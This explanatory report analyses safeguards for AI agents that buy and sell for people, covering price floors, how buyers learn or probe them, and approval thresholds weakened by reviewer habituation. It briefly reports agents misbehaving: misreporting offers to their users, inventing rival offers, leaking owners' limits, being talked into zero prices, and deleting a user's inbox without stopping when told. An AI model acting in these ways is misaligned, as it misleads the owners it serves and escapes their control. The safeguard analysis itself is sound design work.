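Suppose the ideal price for the desk is between $100 and $200, and the agent tends to settle for $10 too little. That is a softness of 0.1, and the best floor is $110. The ideal price is above $120 in four sales out of five, and in those sales the agent settles above the floor, so the seller still gets $10 less than she should. The floor removes only 13 per cent of the loss from a mildly soft agent like this one.

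Raising the floor further does not help. At $120 the expected loss is 0.0100, the same as with no floor, because the loss from buyers who refuse the higher price cancels out the gain from those who accept it. At $130 the expected loss is 0.0153, about 50% higher than with no floor. At the other extreme, when *b* reaches one half, the best floor sets the price in every sale, so the owner would do just as well to set a fixed price of $150 and not rely on the agent's judgement.

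Making the agent less soft works much better. If a different model or better instructions cut its typical concession from $10 to $5, the loss without any floor falls by 75 per cent, from 0.0100 to 0.0025. For a mildly soft agent, the owner's choice of model therefore matters more than her choice of floor.

The model's agent is always soft by the same amount, but real agents also make occasional wild mistakes, and floors are most useful against those. If the desk seller's agent is persuaded one evening that $1 is a fair price, a floor of $110 saves her $109. A rule against discounts of 80 per cent would have helped the owner of the British shop even without an estimate of *b*. The derivation also assumes that the agent learns the ideal price correctly and that the owner knows how soft her agent is. She might estimate the softness from past sales, but she would need many of them and some idea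 of what each buyer would have paid.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to a buyer. If her agent tends to pay 0.1 too much, her best ceiling is 0.9, which removes the same 13 per cent.

### When the buyer learns the floor

So far we have assumed that the buyer doesn't know the floor. Suppose the desk buyer learns that it is $110 and refuses to pay more. If the agent gives in, the price is $110 whatever the seller's ideal, and her expected loss is (0.9³ + 0.1³)/3, or 0.243. That is about 24 times her expected loss with no floor.

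With a softness of 0.1, the floor reduces the expected loss only if the buyer learns it in fewer than about one negotiation in 175. The agents in Liu's tests told the counterparty their owner's limit in at least one in 50 episodes. With a softness of 0.3, the floor saves so much more that it is worth having even if the buyer learns it half the time.

These figures assume a buyer who exploits the leak completely, which the agents in Anthropic's staff market did not always do. But the calculation is still a good reason to keep the floor out of the prompt. If only the checking code has the figure, the agent cannot repeat it to the buyer. The drawback is that the agent has to draft offers without the figure, so the code will block some of them and the agent will have to try again.

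A buyer can also discover a floor by testing it. If an agent accepts any price at or above its floor and refuses any below, a buyer can find a floor between $100 and $200 to the nearest dollar with seven hypothetical questions, each halving the remaining range. Kasbah's separate desired price offers some protection, because an agent still asking for $170 will refuse $165 even if its floor is $110. But a buyer can get around this by waiting for the asking price to fall. The agent selling the ace of spades lowered its price by about 4 every 19 seconds, so a buyer with no competitors could have waited until it reached 50.

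AP2 restricts who sees the buyer's spending limit. The limit is in the open Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment companies, while the shop receives the Checkout Mandates. However, a shop that processes its own payments, as AP2 allows, may see the limit when it checks the Payment Mandate. The shop has already signed the price by then, so the buyer does not pay more for this pair of shoes, but the shop could keep the figure for her next purchase.

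### Discounts, promises and costs

A floor fails if the code compares it with the wrong number. The furniture shop lists an oak table at $2,000, pays its supplier $1,400 for it and limits discounts to 10 per cent. The chatbot gives a customer 10 per cent off for joining the mailing list, another 10 per cent for buying that evening and another 10 per cent for collecting the table. A check on each discount separately passes all three, but the price falls from $2,000 to $1,800, then $1,620, then $1,458, and the shop's profit falls to $58. The check has to compare the floor with the final price, after every discount code the customer can still use.

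Concessions can also build up over several transactions. For buyers, AP2's *Payment Mandate* addresses this with a budget, which limits the total an agent may spend under one mandate. The page's separate examples include a $100.50 limit on a single payment, a monthly purchase that can recur 12 times and a total budget of $1,000. If all three applied, nine payments at the highest amount would come to $904.50, and the code would reject a tenth. A seller could keep a similar running total of discounts, refunds and credits. It should include all three, because Claudius gave more refunds and credits after its manager cut down on discounts.

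If the owner has put a price on a promise such as Friday delivery, the code can easily check it by subtracting $25 for the van and comparing the rest with the floor. But she can't put a price on the risk of giving a stranger her home address, and the agent can promise things she never thought to list. The safest rule for unlisted promises is to hold the message until she has read it, but then she is approving terms herself again.

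Finally, costs can change after the owner has set the floor. If the supplier raises the price of the oak table from $1,400 to $1,900, a floor of $1,800 lets the chatbot lose $100 on each table it sells without failing the check. Kasbah's users could change their agents' price limits at any time, but they had to notice that a change was needed. A shop could instead have its software calculate the floor from the current cost, say as cost plus 10 per cent. The floor for the table would then rise to $2,090, above its list price of $2,000. The chatbot would turn away customers willing to pay full price, and unless the software also alerted the owner, she might assume that sales had dropped because it was a quiet week.

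## Approval before the agent commits

The second main safeguard is approval. The agent may discuss a deal with the buyer, but it cannot close one until the owner has seen the exact terms and agreed to them. An owner who holds back her agent's unlisted promises until she has read them is using this safeguard.

### Who learns what, and when

In the unsupervised desk sale, the buyer knew the terms at 14:10, but the seller didn't know them until 21:00. The seller could have avoided this by reading every offer before it went out, but then she would have had to answer each round of haggling herself. It is less work for her to let the agent make proposals that it tells the buyer are subject to her approval. The buyer still reads "$155" before she does, but he knows that it is not yet a promise, so he has less reason to act on it by selling his old desk.

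The sale would then go as follows:

1. The seller writes in the listing that an assistant answers messages and that only she can confirm a sale.
2. At 14:10 the agent proposes $155 with delivery on Friday. Ordinary code, not the language model, adds "subject to the seller's confirmation" to the message.
3. At 14:20 the buyer says yes. Because the agent's message was conditional, the law would most naturally treat his reply as an offer to buy, which the seller can accept or refuse.
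4. The software fixes the terms, including the price, delivery, date and any extras, and sends them to the seller with the messages they came from. She should not have to rely on the agent's summary, since the agents in Pan and colleagues' experiment sometimes misreported offers to their own users.
5. The seller approves, refuses or asks for a change.
6. If she approves, the code sends the buyer an acceptance containing exactly those terms, and the sale becomes binding.

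The statement in the listing that only the owner can confirm a sale has legal value, because a buyer who has read it can hardly claim to have believed the agent could. A private price floor does not reduce the agent's apparent authority. The agent can still undermine the listing's protection by writing "It's yours, see you Friday!", so the software that checks its drafts has to block anything that sounds like an acceptance.

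The seller's approval must also apply to one fixed set of terms. Suppose she approves $155 with collection, and the buyer then asks for delivery. If she approved "the sale to this buyer", the agent can add delivery, and the cost of the van takes her proceeds below her minimum in a deal she thinks she checked. Any change to the terms by either side should therefore cancel the approval and start a new request. AP2's signed mandates do something similar for purchases by tying each payment to one basket.

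Approval requests should also expire, because a price that suited the seller on Monday may not suit her on Thursday. Requests from Grok Bot, the personal agent from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, expire after about ten minutes if they come from work that started without the user. Someone in a meeting may miss a request in that time, but an unanswered request should count as a refusal.

Approving the final terms comes too late for anything the agent has already given away. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* warns users that an approval "does not reverse work already completed". If the agent sends the seller's address while discussing the price, she cannot take it back by refusing the deal. The agent should send the address only with the acceptance.

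### When to ask

An owner who has to approve everything loses much of the benefit of delegating. An approval threshold is a rule for which deals or terms she must approve before the agent may commit. She can decide where to set it by weighing the likely benefits of an approval request against its likely drawbacks.

Let *p* be the chance that she would reject the terms, and *L* the loss she avoids by rejecting them. Asking costs *c* of her time, whatever she answers. While she makes up her mind, the counterparty leaves with probability *q*, and she then misses the gain *S* that the deal would have brought her. The agent should ask if

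*pL* > *c* + *qS*

The figures below are illustrative.

| | $20 item | $2,000 item |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rejection, *p* | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Loss avoided, *L* | $4 | $200 |
| **Expected saving, *pL*** | **$0.40** | **$20** |
| Owner's time, *c* | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Chance the counterparty leaves, *q* | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Gain from the deal, *S* | $8 | $200 |
| **Expected cost, *c* + *qS*** | **$0.90** | **$10.50** |
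| Decision | Do not ask | Ask |

For the $20 item, asking would not pay even if the buyer were certain to wait, because the owner's time alone costs more than the request saves. It would pay only if she were likely to reject more than 22.5 per cent of such deals. For the $2,000 item, 5.25 per cent is enough. But if buyers of expensive items are impatient and more than 9.75 per cent of them leave, the agent should stop asking about those too. (The rule slightly overstates the cost of asking, since some of the buyers who leave would have taken bad deals with them.)

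Fifty cents is one minute for someone who values her time at $30 an hour, but people can decide much faster. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who do not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day. Those who had to approve every action spent 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each, which is worth 7 cents at that rate. The answer for the $20 item stays the same, since $0.07 + $0.40 is more than $0.40, but it would change if the owner's time cost one cent and the buyer were slightly more patient. For cheap items, the decision depends on small numbers that nobody knows well.

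Whatever threshold the owner chooses, it is safer to enforce it in code than to rely on the agent to apply it, as with a price floor. The code can withhold the acceptance until the owner taps a button. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it then began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

### Why an amount is a poor threshold

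The simplest threshold is an amount, such as "ask me about any sale above $500". A furniture shop could also set a threshold by kind of term (ask about anything beyond price and collection), by running total (ask once one buyer's purchases pass $500 in a week) or by distance from a reference price (ask about any price more than 10 per cent below the usual one). The table applies all four thresholds to invented sales.

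| Sale | Amount | Kind of term | Running total | Distance from usual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak table at $1,950, usually $2,000, collected | Ask | – | Ask | – |
| Lamp at $40, usually $42, with free replacement for life | – | Ask | – | – |
| Twelve chairs, sold singly to one buyer at $92, usually $100 | – | – | Ask, from the sixth chair | – |
| Cabinet at $300, usually $450, collected | – | – | – | Ask |

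The amount rule interrupts the owner to approve the oak table, which is a good sale, and lets the other three sales through. The lamp sale brings in $40 but may oblige the shop to supply lamps for decades. Robb's keyboard sale also had a low price and a costly term. An order for all twelve chairs would have come to $1,104 and gone to the owner, so the buyer avoided her by asking for one at a time. An agent trying to finish its task could split a large purchase in the same way without anyone intending to evade the rule.

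In the formula, the amount is a rough guide to *L* and the distance from the usual price is a rough guide to *p*. Neither is much use alone, because 10 per cent off a $20 item is only $2. The shop would do better to total the discounts in dollars and have the agent ask the owner when one buyer's discounts pass, say, $75 in a week. Under that rule, the agent could sell the oak table without asking, but would have to ask about the cabinet and the tenth chair. With a second rule for unusual terms, which would cover the lamp, the agent would ask about each doubtful sale but not about the good one.

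Both rules have weak points. The woman selling her only desk has no sales records from which to set a reference price. If the agent looks up the comparison itself, a counterparty can mislead it by inventing a rival offer, as some Claude models did to suppliers in Andon Labs' simulations.

An approval rule for certain kinds of term needs software that can recognise them. Yan built a classifier, running on Claude Sonnet 5, that sorts an agent's tools by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. When Yan simulated a ban on each kind of action, the classifier missed 14 per cent of the tools that the ban covered and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced misses to 11 per cent but raised needless interruptions to 7 per cent. The classifier read only the tools' descriptions. Promises in a chat are probably harder to sort, because a buyer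 and an agent can word the same promise in many ways.

### How carefully people read the requests

The formula assumes that an owner spots every bad deal she is shown. If she catches only a fraction *r* of them, a request saves *rpL* instead of *pL*. For the $2,000 item, a request saves more than it costs only if *r* is above 10.50 / 20, or 52.5 per cent.

The largest recent experiment found a much lower rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's programming agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests. At a refusal rate of 13.6 per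 cent, asking about the $2,000 item would save $2.72 and cost $10.50.

This figure needs some care because the testers were working in an artificial environment where a disaster would not have harmed them, and because Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. A computer command is also much harder to read than "$155, delivery Friday". The lower rate late in a session fits what psychologists call habituation, a weakening response to a repeated signal. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

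Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most of these requests are probably for harmless commands, so the high rate alone does not show carelessness. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans come up less often and concern what the user wants done, which may be why she reads them.

Yan's experiment is closer to shopping. During the simulated day, the agent tried seven things that nobody had asked for, including two purchases. One group of people reviewed every action. A second group reviewed only the actions that an automatic reviewer passed on to them, and a third wrote their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. The table shows what share of the requests for the two purchases people approved.

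| Unrequested purchase | Approving every action | Automatic reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |

If every approval was a mistake, the people asked to approve every action caught roughly two thirds of the bad purchases, which is enough to justify asking about the $2,000 item. Those with their own rules caught 39 per cent, which is too few to justify it. But some participants may have wanted the insurance, and no one was spending real money.

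Oddly, the people who had written rules were the most lenient. Fatigue is not an obvious explanation, because they saw fewer requests, 10.9 on average against 18. They also settled little in advance. Thirty-one of the 35 chose "ask" for spending, and across all kinds of action, 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group had a participant's explicit approval. They may have felt that a request was safe because it had come through their own rules. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the groups may have differed from the start. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, including those who had just let most of the unrequested actions through.

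Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in real work, through 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Reviewers did not become more lenient towards code written by people in the same projects. The agents received updates during those months, so their code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. The fall in comments still suggests that reviewers were looking less closely.

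The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, perhaps because of a growing backlog. Someone who wants a second-hand desk will not usually wait that long, so *q* may rise as the owner's attention falls.

Automation bias is a related problem, in which people accept a machine's output without checking it properly. In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found that people with a mostly reliable automated aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than people who had no aid. A green tick beside the price on an approval screen could likewise lead an owner to overlook the delivery date underneath.

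Many people eventually turn off approval requests. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. According to earlier company figures reported by The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent as they gain experience. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 reports, the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 reports, the request had shown the user a command without making its effect clear.

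Payment companies expect shoppers to go the same way. An executive at Visa told Fortune (2026) that people will at first approve most of their agents' purchases, but that after a thousand approvals the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating a run of approvals as a reason to stop checking, because it may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. A thousand approvals at two seconds each are weak evidence that the owner wanted those deals, and if she then stops checking, she will probably not find out whether she did.

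Asking the owner for approval less often, but with more information each time, should help. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at points during a task instead of only at the end. In a negotiation, the agent might ask the owner one question before its first big concession, when she can still say that she is in no hurry to sell. The final request could include a comparison price, since Anthropic's employees seem to have needed one to notice their poor deals.

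### The advantage of not being able to agree

The need to ask has drawbacks, but it may also help an agent bargain. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator who cannot concede may do better than one who can. He imagined a buyer, willing to pay $20,000 for a house, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. At $16,001 the house would now cost him $21,001, more than it is worth to him. He can truthfully tell the seller that he will not go above $16,000, and a seller who would rather have $16,000 than no sale has to give in.

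Schelling saw that sending an agent with rigid instructions can have the same effect as the bet, if the other side can see that they are rigid. In the desk sale, the seller would accept $150 and the buyer would pay $190. If the buyer knows that the code will block any sale below $180, his best choice is to pay $180, and the seller gets $30 of the $40 between them. Disclosing the floor helps her because it is well above her reservation price. But if the buyer has sent an agent that cannot pay more than $160, there is no deal and both owners lose.

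An agent that has to ask its owner is in a weaker position than this, because the buyer knows she can say yes. He may still offer a little more to be sure of her approval. He also can't talk to her directly. The journalists who talked Claudius into cutting every price to zero were talking to the agent that controlled the checkout. A buyer who spends an hour flattering an agent without that power gets only a bad proposal, which the owner can refuse in a few seconds if she reads it.

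The buyer has reasons to dislike the arrangement, most obviously the delay. If 5 per cent of buyers leave each time the agent pauses to ask its owner, 23 per cent will have left after five pauses. For the $2,000 item, that raises the owner's expected cost of asking from $10.50 to about $48, well above the $20 that approval saves her.

Buyers may also suspect a trick. Fisher and Ury's negotiation handbook, *Getting to Yes* (1981), describes people who appear to have full authority, obtain the other side's final concession, and then reveal that someone else must approve the deal, which gives them a second chance to ask for more. Fisher and Ury advise the other side to treat the agreement as a draft that both parties may reopen. If the desk buyer has moved from $140 to $155 and then hears that the owner wants $165, he might well go back to $140, or leave and write a bad review.

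A similar problem arose when BMW Toronto withdrew its chatbot's offer to Giacomelli. If Quinn had said in the first message that a manager must approve every price, the refusal would have been disappointing but hardly a broken promise. An early notice is also fairer to the buyer, because he can keep his old desk until the seller confirms. But if a shop often rejects its agent's proposals, customers will stop taking them seriously and ask for a person.

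### What current agents ask their owners to confirm

The Los Angeles Times reports that Robb began testing Grok Bot after he disconnected Muse from most of his apps. Like Muse, it relies on a second layer of software to decide when to ask for approval. According to xAI, most of Grok Bot's actions run automatically. When one needs approval, a card in the chat shows the proposed operation and its inputs. The user can allow it once, deny it, or choose "Always allow", which can save a rule for similar actions.

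OpenAI gives users more levels to choose from. Its *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists "always ask", "allow read actions", "allow low-risk actions" and, for some apps, "allow all actions". It includes sending a message and making a purchase among the actions that may need more review. Some approval cards also offer "always allow", but not for actions that require an additional safety review or for people using ChatGPT through an employer's managed account.

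Purchases get a stricter check. In November 2026 OpenAI launched a payment feature for its personal agents, called dots. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet* explains that the user sees the merchant, the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan. OpenAI plans to let users delegate routine purchases later, with rules on amounts, product categories and time periods. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) compares the scan to the one Muse requires. CBS News' *You can now buy things through ChatGPT with new "Checkout" tool* (2025) reports that Amazon's "Buy for Me", which orders from other companies' websites, takes customers to a checkout page to confirm each order.

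| Product | What the owner sees before approving | Whether she can switch off later requests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with connected apps | The app and the proposed action | For many actions, but not those needing extra safety review |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Merchant, items, total and card | Not at launch |
| Grok Bot | The operation and its inputs | Yes, by saving a rule |
| Amazon's Buy for Me | Delivery address, taxes, shipping fees and payment method | She confirms at a checkout page each time |

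Payment features have the most detailed screens, but they cover purchases where the price is already final. A selling agent commits its owner by sending a message, and OpenAI's levels sort messages by risk, not by what they promise. A user who wants to review offers but not small talk therefore has to specify that another way. Dots have custom rules that let some actions run without approval, send others for approval and block the rest, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*. If users choose as Yan's participants did, most will require approval.

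Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* suggests a fuller instruction. The dot should show its owner the exact wording and recipients of every message, make no commitments without asking, and not treat approval of one message as approval of the next. The article also warns that a budget is a limit, not permission to buy. It points out that dots can pay with cards saved on shops' websites, so an owner should ask for the same confirmation there as in the Wallet.

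xAI recommends telling Grok Bot to show the current value, the proposed value and the expected impact before it asks for approval to change an advertising budget. The desk seller could ask for the same. Her screen at 14:20 would read: "The desk is listed at $200. The buyer offers $155 with delivery on Friday. The van costs $25, so you would keep $130. Your minimum is $150."
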